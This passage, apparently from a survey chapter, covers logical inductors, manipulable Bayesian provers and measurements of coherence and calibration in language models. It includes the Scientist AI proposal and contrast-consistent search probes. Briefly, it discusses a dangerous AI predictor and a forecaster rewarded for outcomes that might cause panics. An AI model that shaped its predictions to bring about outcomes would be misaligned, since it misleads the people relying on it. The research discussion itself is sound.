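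The same reasoning extends to predicting data. If the language contains symbols for a series of observations that the axioms don't mention, the limiting credences give every finite series at least a constant fraction of its weight in Solomonoff's universal mixture. The limiting credences also give positive weight to all of ZFC's infinitely many axioms being true together, if those axioms are consistent.

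These bounds exclude only extreme opinions. If A is the claim that the invisible planet from the first section exists, a limiting credence of 0.99 in A satisfies Non-Dogmatism, and it satisfies the Occam Bounds if C is small enough.

### Calibration at a limit point

Dawid's theorem concerns a forecaster's beliefs about their own record, but the calibration theorem for logical inductors concerns which sentences are true. It applies to any sequence of sentences that a program can quickly write out and PA can decide. The theorem covers the case where the inductor gives infinitely many of these sentences a credence near 80% on the day their turn comes. If the proportion of true sentences among them converges, it converges to about 80%. If it doesn't converge, the theorem guarantees only that the proportion keeps coming back arbitrarily close to some fixed value at or near 80%.

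Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the weaker guarantee with blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. The sentences in each block are all true if a particular, very distant digit of π is even, and all false if it is odd. Someone who can't predict these digits should give every sentence a credence of 50%. But the proportion of true sentences so far is at least 90% at the end of each true block and at most 10% at the end of each false one. This proportion matches the forecasts only while passing through 50%, so a sensible forecaster's record looks very poor most of the time.

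Feedback removes the problem. If the tested forecasts are far enough apart for an efficient program to work out the earlier answers before the next forecast, the average error tends to 0.

A logical inductor can also handle weather that reacts to the forecast. Let the nth sentence be "on day n, my credence in this sentence is below 80%". The credences converge to 80%, and 80% is again a limit point of the proportion of true sentences. A test with a sharp boundary at 80% would still show that the forecaster is miscalibrated, since every sentence with a credence below 80% is true and all the others are false. The theorem holds because it covers only tests with gradual boundaries, a restriction needed for the same reason that trading strategies must be continuous.

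### Machines that never halt

The machine described earlier searches for a contradiction in PA. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, a logical inductor's credence on day n that the machine will halt within f(n) steps tends to 0. This holds even if f grows extremely fast. On day 1,000, for example, f(n) could be 10 raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

An agent that expected every machine to run forever would also pass this test. But a logical inductor also learns to expect halting. If a program can quickly list machines that all halt, the inductor's credence on day n that the nth machine halts tends to 1, even if running the machine would take far longer than n days. A logical inductor also comes to trust a consistent theory not to produce a contradiction within f(n) characters. Given a list of inconsistent theories, it becomes confident that they are inconsistent long before anyone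 finds the contradictions.

### Trust in later credences

A logical inductor satisfies an approximate form of Reflection. Its credence on day n in the nth sentence of any quickly computable sequence gets ever closer to the credence that it expects to have on a given later day. The Self-Trust theorem is roughly the conditional version:

P_now(A | P_later(A) > p) is at least about p.

This would be false if taken literally. Let A be the sentence "my later credence in this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later credence is 0.5 or more, A is false, so the present credence in A conditional on that should be 0.

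The theorem therefore uses a softened threshold, a weight that is 0 for later credences up to p and rises steadily to 1 at p + δ, for some small δ. A logical inductor that supposes its later credence in A is exactly 0.5 gives A a credence near 0. If it supposes only that the later credence is extremely close to 0.5, it gives A a credence of about 0.5. The softened threshold lets the inductor trust its later judgment in general without trusting it on sentences designed to defeat that judgment.

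A counter-inductivist can also satisfy Reflection, so self-trust alone is no sign of good judgment. A logical inductor has better grounds for trusting itself, because the criterion that leads to its self-trust also makes its credences converge to the truth about everything PA can prove or refute. But the criterion only rules out exploitation by polynomial-time traders. If finding a flaw in the later credences takes longer than that, the criterion doesn't require the agent to notice the flaw or to trust those credences any less.

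### Absurd beliefs for any finite time

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains a logical inductor if we replace its credences on any finite number of days with whatever we like, a property they call closure under finite perturbations. A logical inductor could therefore give every sentence a credence of 0 on day 23, or be certain for the first billion days that 1 + 1 = 3. This is possible because exploitation requires unlimited profit, and traders can make only a limited profit from a finite number of bad days.

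Any finite record of credences, however absurd, could therefore be the start of a logical inductor's record. A person could live for 30,000 days without holding a sensible opinion and still satisfy the criterion.

One might hope for a deadline by which the credences would have improved. But no computable function gives, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the credence in that theorem stays within that margin of 1. If there were such a function, a program could decide whether any sentence A is a theorem of PA:

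1. Search for a proof of A, and answer "yes" if the search finds one.
2. Meanwhile, check the credence in A against the deadlines for ever smaller margins, and answer "no" if A misses one.

If A is a theorem, the search finds a proof, and A never misses a deadline. If A isn't a theorem, Non-Dogmatism keeps its limiting credence below 1, so A eventually misses a deadline. The program would therefore always correctly determine whether A is a theorem, which computability theory rules out.

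### Two desirable conditions in conflict

If PA is consistent, it can't refute "PA is inconsistent". Non-Dogmatism therefore implies that the limiting credence in that sentence is positive. The agent becomes confident that the machine won't halt by any particular deadline, but its credence that the machine will eventually halt doesn't tend to zero. This is the nonstandard belief that Gaifman's condition excludes.

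Even a small credence can do harm. In the earlier choice between $10 now and $1,000 when the machine halts, a patient agent would wait forever if its limiting credence in halting were above 1%, and the theorems don't guarantee that the limit is below 1%.

No logical inductor can avoid this, because Non-Dogmatism holds for all of them. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up Gaifman's condition because no computable agent can satisfy it and also be coherent in the limit.

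Non-Dogmatism partly compensates for this by letting the agent explore any consistent extension of PA, including those with false axioms. If a logical inductor for PA conditions its credences on a sentence that PA can't refute, the result is a logical inductor for PA plus that sentence. For example, the agent can suppose that PA is inconsistent, which it could not sensibly do if its credence in that claim had gone to 0.

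### Misleading an agent with true theorems

A more familiar design starts with a computable prior over the sentences of arithmetic and conditionalizes on each theorem as the prover finds it. Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) that an adversary can manipulate such an agent without telling it anything false. A version of the argument due mainly to Garrabrant assumes that the prior is computable, obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and gives every theorem of PA a positive credence. Let x be a sentence with a credence strictly between 0 and 1.

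1. Some theorem t has a credence of at most 1/2 given x. If every theorem had more than 1/2, every refutable sentence would have less than 1/2, and a program could use these credences to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. No program can do this.
2. Since t is a theorem, "if x, then t" is a theorem too. The adversary shows the agent a proof of it.
3. This rules out the possibility that x is true and t is false, which accounted for at least half of the credence in x. It leaves the possibilities in which x is false untouched. The odds on x therefore fall by at least half.

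The adversary can repeat this with new theorems, or raise the credence in x by doing the same to its negation. If each proof exactly halves or doubles the odds, ten halvings lower a credence of 0.5 to about 0.001, and twenty doublings then raise it to about 0.999. The swings can go on forever if x is undecidable in PA, and even if x is decidable, the agent may be badly wrong until x is proved or disproved.

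Like the adversary in Belot's example, this one never lies and controls only what the agent sees next. Even without an adversary, an agent that chooses which proofs to look for could mislead itself. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* adds that an adversary with less computing power could use theorems that shift the odds by less than half.

One suggestion was that the agent goes wrong by ignoring how someone selected the proofs, as a person might misjudge the colours in a ball pit if a friend showed them only the red balls. Demski had no good way to model this in 2016.

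Demski's main theorem covers a different agent, which accepts PA's proofs as sound and updates on the fact that a theorem is provable instead of on the theorem itself. This design was appealing because the agent's earlier self would endorse its later updates. It is still open to manipulation, and Demski later wrote in *Questioning GLS-Coherence* that its assumptions were highly questionable as a model of bounded rationality.

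### Eisenstat's prior

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) describes a prior, found by Eisenstat, that resists this manipulation. It is built from a distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability. In the model, nature announces sentences one at a time, drawing each from μ and redrawing any that contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". When the prover finds a theorem, the agent conditionalizes on nature having announced that sentence next, which is more specific than the sentence being true.

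Until the announcements settle x, either x or its negation could come next, so the credence in x stays between μ(x) and 1 − μ(not x). If μ(x) and μ(not x) are both 0.01, no selection of proofs can push the credence below 0.01 or above 0.99.

The credences also converge, whatever the order of the proofs. This is because some finite set of sentences is large enough that nature, as the agent imagines it, will almost certainly settle x before announcing an undecided sentence from outside the set. The sentences in a finite set have only finitely many logical relations, so the prover eventually reveals all it ever will about these, and later theorems hardly affect the credence in x. The limit depends only on which sentences the prover eventually lists, and it is fully coherent if those include every logical truth.

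The protection varies by sentence. In the discussion of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018), a reader points out that the values of μ must sum to 1, so at most a hundred sentences can have a value of 0.01 or more. For the rest, μ doesn't guarantee that credences stay between 0.01 and 0.99. Convergence ensures that the swings eventually die down, but they may be large before then. The agent also never learns that someone is selecting the proofs, because it always expects the next sentence to be a fresh draw from μ.

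Logical inductors resist endless manipulation too, since their credences converge whatever order the prover uses. They are not exactly Bayesian, however, while Eisenstat's agent still updates by conditionalization. In 2018 Demski still regarded logical induction as the gold standard for uncertainty about logic, and hoped that simple priors like Eisenstat's would come to share more of its properties.

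### Variations and open problems

The construction doesn't depend on polynomial time or on arithmetic. Restricting traders to linear time would give a weaker criterion with fewer guarantees. The sentences could also describe the pixels of a webcam image, so one agent would learn about its surroundings and mathematics together.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges that its algorithm's updates are not very transparent. The algorithm sets its credences by searching for a fixed point, so it is hard to say why a particular theorem changed a particular credence. It also can't direct its effort to a chosen question, so someone who wanted its credence in Goldbach's conjecture would have to wait while it worked through everything else.

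For an agent that has to make decisions, a more serious gap is that no theorem guarantees sensible credences conditional on a supposition that PA refutes, because the limiting credence in that supposition is 0. An agent choosing between the $5 and $10 bills needs such conditional credences once PA has ruled out one of its actions. Troll Bridge also remains a problem for agents built on logical inductors.

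Theorists still use logical inductors mainly as idealized reasoners, as in Demski's project on trust. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a practical experiment with a narrow subject and a small collection of fast traders. The experimenters would find approximately stable prices by a standard method such as gradient descent, then check whether the prices came to follow the logical patterns in that subject. Researchers have since applied simple bounded traders to the forecasts of language models.

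## Coherence and calibration in language models

A logical inductor has credences by construction, but a language model only produces text, one short piece (a "token") at a time. Anyone who wants to test a language model's credences must first decide which of its outputs to count as credences.

### What counts as a model's credence

Researchers measure a language model's confidence in a claim in several ways. They can read the probability it assigns to "yes" as its next token, ask it to state a probability, look at its choices (such as which bets it accepts), or ask the same question many times and count the answers.

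A model's token probabilities, stated numbers and choices can disagree because they depend on different things. A token probability reflects how a text is likely to continue, which depends on the question's wording as well as its subject. A stated number is also text, and it tends to be round. A choice also depends on how the model weighs gains against losses.

The probabilities a language model gives a claim and its negation should add up to 1, but they can miss that total by a wide margin. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked the language model Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it didn't. Over 480 such pairs, the model's token probabilities missed the total by 0.293 on average, and its stated probabilities missed it by 0.122. Judged by token probability, the model answered "no" to both questions in 196 pairs. Its stated probabilities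 instead added up to slightly more than 1 on average.

One response is to treat each answer as a noisy sign of an underlying belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number per case could explain a model's answers. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, three prompts asked for a probability in some form and 13 asked for a decision. They inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

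Weaker models were less consistent. A bet that gains two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when the event's probability is above 1/3. An instruction to act whenever the probability is above 1/3 should therefore lead to the same choices, but weaker models often needed a higher probability to take the bet than to act on the instruction. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

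For capable models, then, a stated probability is a reasonable measure of credence. The study did not examine token probabilities, and it shows only that one number can explain the answers. A counter-inductivist who acted consistently on his forecasts would also pass the study's test. The number can change from one conversation to the next. When Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the probabilities the models then stated came from differences in the reasoning.

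### Dutch books against language models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed each of 15 models 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 related events on the next trading day. They then calculated the largest profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee against each model. This profit equals the smallest number d such that changing each probability by at most d would make the whole set coherent.

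In one example, a model assigned probability 0.4000 to the return falling in one range, 0.3833 to the adjacent range, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. At these prices, a bettor who buys a third of a share in each separate range and sells a third of a share in the combined range is certain to gain (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 1.1 cents.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, though this correlation comes from a single forecasting task. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent.

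Random variation explains little of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time. Its incoherence almost disappeared when all 14 questions appeared in one prompt. Incoherence rose when the person asking added an irrelevant remark, such as having had coffee that morning, and it rose most after a remark such as "my gut says the probability is around 70%".

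Training for calibrated probabilities doesn't remove the problem either. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model whose developer trained it to return calibrated probabilities instead of text. The sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation would produce. Its probabilities for three labels, exactly one of which applied, added up to 1.14 on average.

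Extreme confidence can hide incoherence. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared a model's confidence on two-step questions with its confidence on the second step alone, after it was given the answer to the first. The second step can't be harder than the whole question, but the model was more confident about the whole question in 31% of cases when confidence was measured by how often 16 sampled answers agreed. The figure was 4.9% for stated confidence, because the model stated near-certainty about almost everything. A model that is certain of every answer satisfies the rule that the probability of two steps equals the product of their probabilities, since 1 × 1 = 1.

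### The law of total probability

A harder test concerns a hidden fact that the model has to infer. Suppose z ranges over the possible states of such a fact. The law of total probability requires that

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z).

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models against this law in October 2026. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt gives each source's record of past reports. The hidden fact is whether one source, a newspaper, is careful or careless. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

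Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so no answer could influence another. He then compared the model's direct answer for X with the figure calculated from its other answers. All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. Some items gave every number, while others used only words such as "usually". The test also included claims that the models had to piece together from several reports, with invented names so they couldn't answer from memory.

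The residual is the gap between the two figures. Potash measured it in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For probabilities near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent part | Error against the truth | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 500 |
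| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

Potash asked some questions in three wordings and removed the variation between them to calculate the persistent part. This part is a root-mean-square over a subset of the items, so it can exceed the mean residual. GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual, but GLM's answers mostly scatter around coherent values, so averaging several of them would reduce the inconsistency. Gemini's inconsistencies remain when the wording changes. They also differ from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove them.

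Incoherence was a useful warning of error. In every model, larger residuals went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was 0.1 or less. This is partly arithmetic, because two figures that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The residual doesn't show which figure is wrong. When Gemini was very incoherent, the calculated figure was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time, but for Haiku it was closer only 28% of the time.

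A small residual is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct and calculated answers differed by only 1.5 percentage points on average, but its average error was 0.34 log-odds, or about 8 points near 50%. Much of this error comes from prompts that used words instead of numbers. Across all the models, the direct answer's average error was 0.09 log-odds when the prompt stated every number and 0.69 when it used words. For the prompts with words, "truth" means the hidden numbers that Potash used to generate the item, so a model could be wrong simply because it took "usually" to mean 70% instead of 80%. Still, a coherent agent goes wrong in the same way, by reasoning consistently from a mistaken starting point.

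Longer reasoning did not make answers more coherent, either across models or when the same model reasoned for longer about a reworded question. The models did well on questions about the effect of an intervention. The only clear failures were two answers, from DeepSeek and GLM, about the effect of a battery-charging method. Both reported how batteries charged that way had performed. Because technicians had not chosen the method at random, these answers confused evidence with effect, as in the Smoking Lesion.

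The sample was small, with mean residuals calculated from 90 items and the persistent parts from 57. The models also ran with different reasoning settings. The difference between GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 is not statistically significant, but both were clearly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

### Authors who disagree

Some incoherence may come from training. In the first stage, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The ideal predictor assigns each continuation a probability equal to its frequency in that context. Dragonevskiy (2026) proved in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that even this predictor can be incoherent across contexts.

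Suppose half of all authors write that a certain mushroom is safe to eat and half write that it isn't. Of those who call it safe, 80% write formally, compared with 20% of the others.

1. After a formal opening, the probability that the author belongs to the first group is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The ideal predictor therefore gives "safe" a probability of 0.8.
2. After a casual opening, it gives "safe" a probability of 0.2.
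3. A bettor asks casually and buys a ticket on "safe" for 20 cents, then asks formally and sells one for 80 cents. The tickets cancel out whether or not the mushroom is safe, and the bettor keeps 60 cents.

In general, if the two prices are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, buying one ticket at the lower price and selling one at the higher price guarantees a profit of ρ, or ρ/2 per ticket traded.

The predictor's forecasts about the text are perfectly calibrated, because 80% of authors who write formally go on to call the mushroom safe. The incoherence appears only when someone treats a token probability as a credence about the mushroom. The tone of a question is evidence about what an author will write, but not about whether the mushroom is safe. A bigger model or more text wouldn't help, because the example already assumes perfect prediction. Dragonevskiy concludes that training needs an extra term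 that compares answers across contexts.

The theorem describes the ideal result of the first stage of training. Developers then train chat models further on instructions and feedback, and the theorem doesn't determine how much of the incoherence remains.

### Training against bettors

Dragonevskiy also trained models against bettors. Checking a large set of credences for full coherence is computationally intractable in general, so he limited the number of claims in a bet. The logical induction criterion also limits its bettors, but by computing time.

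He first measured four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When he asked all the questions in one format, the typical guaranteed profit was at most 2.4 cents per dollar staked, which was too little to justify the project by a criterion he had set in advance. But bets across two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English, earned 15 cents on average against the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6 cents against the 7-billion one. The theorem predicts this kind of incoherence, although he noticed the pattern only after seeing the data.

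In the first training experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to answer factual questions with a training penalty equal to the bettor's profit. The bettor could bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two formats. Over four runs, incoherence on new negations averaged 0.003, compared with 0.331 for models trained only on the facts.

However, half of the runs collapsed. The models became coherent but their credences stopped tracking the truth, and their accuracy on simple chains of inference fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two ways for this to happen. A model can give every claim a credence of 0.5, which leaves the bettor nothing to exploit but doesn't indicate which claims are true, or it can hold extreme credences that are consistent with each other but unrelated to the facts.

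He then added a calibration term, a penalty on the squared error for claims whose truth was known. Eight of ten runs now avoided collapse. Average incoherence on negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 with neither the bettor nor the calibration term. Factual accuracy was slightly higher, at 84.8% compared with 83.2%. In further runs, the calibration term alone reduced incoherence on negations to 0.118 but did not improve coherence across formats, so the bettor produced that improvement.

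Results for larger models were mixed. Training worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from another family, though one of six runs missed the stability standard. At 7 billion parameters, training removed nearly all the incoherence on negations, but one of four runs ended with factual accuracy close to chance. This did not happen in a small follow-up with different settings.

The 7-billion-parameter model also showed that a low incoherence score can be misleading. Before this training, its incoherence within a single format was already close to zero, but it gave almost every claim a credence near 0 or 1. A model that is always certain can pass many of the tests even if its credences have no relation to the truth. SmolLM3-3B, by contrast, was more confident about real facts than about invented ones.

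The trained models are tiny by current standards, and the test questions came from the same templates as the training questions. Dragonevskiy kept the advance criteria in his own files instead of registering them externally. He also points out that bets on logical relations can't correct a coherent flat-earther, since facts enter training only through claims whose truth is known.

### Predictable changes of mind

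A Bayesian's successive credences form a martingale because of Reflection, and researchers can check whether a language model's do too. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran such checks on simple artificial tasks in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* and found substantial violations of the martingale property.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer each of a set of ordinary multiple-choice questions repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Since the model's own answers were the only new information, its average probabilities should not have changed, but they drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. Stable averages are necessary for a martingale but don't guarantee one.

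Kim and colleagues then trained the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones, which greatly reduced the drift. They proved that the result is close to a martingale if the probabilities match at all pairs of future steps, but they trained only on pairs within the first six steps. Calibration didn't reliably improve. On one set of science questions, the original model's calibration error was 0.125. After training, it was 0.085 with five sample answers in the prompt and 0.194 with one.

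Models' stated beliefs also change predictably as they reason in words. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) fitted a line relating the belief a model expressed at one point in its reasoning to the change that followed. A slope of 0.1 means that a claim that starts at 90% gains, on average, 8 percentage points more per step than one that starts at 10%. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, so reasoning tended to reinforce the models' existing beliefs. The slope averaged 0.04 for forecasting questions and 0.10 for questions about values. Forecasts tended to be less accurate where the slope was larger.

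The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and another model, GPT-4o, rated how strongly each passage expressed a belief. This test also differs from Reflection because the slope measures what happens on average, while Reflection concerns what an agent expects. A counter-inductivist watching a long run of heads makes updates that everyone else can predict, but he satisfies Reflection because he expected tails each time. So when new evidence comes from outside, a model could satisfy Reflection and still fail such a test because it forecasts the evidence badly.

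### Calibration and invented facts

In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala argued that calibrated language models must hallucinate, that is, sometimes present invented claims as facts. Dragonevskiy notes that the argument applies to models that have to answer even when the relevant facts are missing from their training data.

No pattern helps to predict the birthdays of obscure people. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a model's training text appeared only once. A standard statistical estimate is that about 20% of the birthday statements in further text from the same source would be new. If the model matches these frequencies, about 20% of its own birthday statements must also be new. It can't distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of these new statements will be false.

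Here, "calibrated" describes how often the model writes each kind of statement, which can differ from the confidence it reports. When asked about someone's birthday, a model could give every date a credence of 1/365, which is well calibrated, but still invent birthdays when writing a biography. If it wrote "I don't know" instead, it would avoid the false statements but no longer match the frequencies in the text.

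Kalai, Vempala and two co-authors extended the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They related generating text to the seemingly easier task of classifying statements as valid or invalid, and showed that a model that often misclassifies statements must also often generate errors. They also blamed common tests, which give a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know", so guessing can only help. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost three, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% confident.

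### Guarantees that survive training

The Dutch book theorem applies fully to language models because it concerns a finite list of numbers, regardless of what produced them. The accuracy argument for coherence also applies fully, because moving incoherent credences to the nearest coherent ones lowers their total squared error whatever the facts turn out to be. Multicalibration applies too, because someone with outcome data can correct any predictor's forecasts.

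Even these results may not give users what they want. When Dragonevskiy corrected an untrained model's credences in this way, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases. This is consistent with the theorem, because squared error can fall even when accuracy does too. Suppose a model gives a true claim a credence of 0.55 in one wording and 0.10 in another. Averaging them gives 0.325 for both, which lowers the total squared error from 1.01 to 0.91 but leaves the model below 0.5 in both wordings instead of one.

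Results about learning over time depend on assumptions that ordinary training doesn't satisfy. Dawid's theorem assumes a single prior and feedback after every forecast, but a model in a new conversation usually has no record of its earlier forecasts. The proof that conditionalizers satisfy Reflection doesn't cover a model whose credences drift as it rereads its own answers. A logical inductor faces every efficient trader forever, but Dragonevskiy's models faced bets on at most two claims for 1,000 training steps. Their parameters stayed fixed after that, so nothing ensures that the remaining errors shrink.

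### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, have proposed a design called Scientist AI, in which training itself would aim at Bayesian credences. Its core is a Predictor that estimates the probabilities of statements and has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory.

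The Predictor learns from text in which most claims appear as reports. "This mushroom is safe" becomes "the author wrote that this mushroom is safe", and whether the mushroom is safe becomes a separate, unknown fact that might explain the report. This addresses the problem of disagreeing authors, because the Predictor can expect formal and casual authors to write different things and still have a single credence that the mushroom is safe.

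The training objective penalizes inconsistent probabilities for the unknown facts, and it reaches its minimum only when the Predictor's probabilities match the Bayesian posterior, the result of conditionalizing a prior on the data. The Predictor can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations, and the two methods should agree. Potash designed his test to compare the same two methods in models without this training.

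Training never rewards a prediction for its effects. In the bank-run example, rewarding analysts whose published forecasts come true could favour one who causes panics. The Predictor would treat publication as an intervention and estimate its effects. If several forecasts would each come true if published, a separate program would choose between them by explicit rules that people can inspect.

The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues group Predictors by how well they meet the training objective. The bound is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could raise such a share. If, hypothetically, the share were one in a million and training could raise it a hundredfold, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The bound is useful only if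 both the share and the factor are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which training never rewards.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents its work as a mathematical framework. Bengio and colleagues specify what the text-rewriting step must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it, and their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of infinite data and computation. They also assume that the Predictor will learn to judge facts in areas where its data consist almost entirely of reports.

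The theorem measures danger by the Bayesian posterior rather than by the truth. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not be enough for the posterior to reflect a hazard, and that someone could design the prior to steer the posterior. If the prior were dogmatic, a Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would be dogmatic too.

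## Coherent falsehoods in language models

Half of the models in Dragonevskiy's first training runs became coherent but inaccurate. Other researchers have still hoped to use consistency to find correct answers in a model's internal computations. Those computations may carry the right answer even when the model repeats a popular misconception, and people can't label the answers to questions they can't answer themselves. Since truths are consistent with one another, a search for something consistent inside the model might find the correct answers without labels, but false alternatives can be just as consistent.

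### Contrast-consistent search

As a language model reads text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that estimates something from these activations, such as the probability that a statement is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained probes without giving them correct answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has three steps.

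1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probe's credences in the "Yes" and "No" texts. Adjust the probe to minimize the average over all pairs of

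(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two credences add up to 1. Giving every text a credence of 0.5 would achieve that, but the second term would then be 0.25. Giving every text a credence of 0 would make the second term zero, but the first term would then be 1. Both terms are zero only if the probe gives one text in each pair a credence of 1 and the other a credence of 0.

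Across ten sets of questions and five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. Misleading prompts that began with a series of wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not lower the probe's accuracy.

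The formula doesn't determine which of the two answers is true. A probe that reversed every verdict would score equally well on it, so Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

### Why any feature passes

The reversed probe is one of many that satisfy the constraint perfectly. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every way of dividing the questions into two groups does so. If h is any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, then setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes the first term (h − h)² = 0. The second term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

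| Probe | "Are cats mammals?" (p⁺, p⁻) | "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" (p⁺, p⁻) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Truth reversed | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| "Yes" to any question under ten words | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| No opinion | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |

A second theorem covers probes with intermediate credences. Replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on any set of questions reverses the probe's answers to those questions but doesn't change a symmetrical version of the loss.

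These theorems show that the rival probes exist, but they don't show that training will find them or that a simple probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what training finds. In one experiment, they asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. In many of the 50 runs, contrast-consistent search instead identified the added word every time.

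A more realistic distractor was the opinion of a character called Alice. When the prompt said that Alice thought a review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, the prompt only implied what she would say. It included earlier examples in which she identified the topics of short texts correctly, except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes then gave the wrong answers Alice would have given about companies, but did well on other topics.

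Farquhar and colleagues also compared contrast-consistent search with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which activations vary most and does not use consistency. The two methods made similar predictions. This suggests that contrast-consistent search picks out the most prominent difference between the activations, and that it finds truth when truth is that difference.

More consistency conditions would probably exclude a random word, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that such conditions would single out a model's own knowledge. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent. This is the isolation objection applied to rival systems of belief inside one model. However, the experiments don't prove that the probes found a representation of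 Alice's beliefs. As Farquhar and colleagues note, a probe could get the same result in the first Alice test by detecting whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the answer.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

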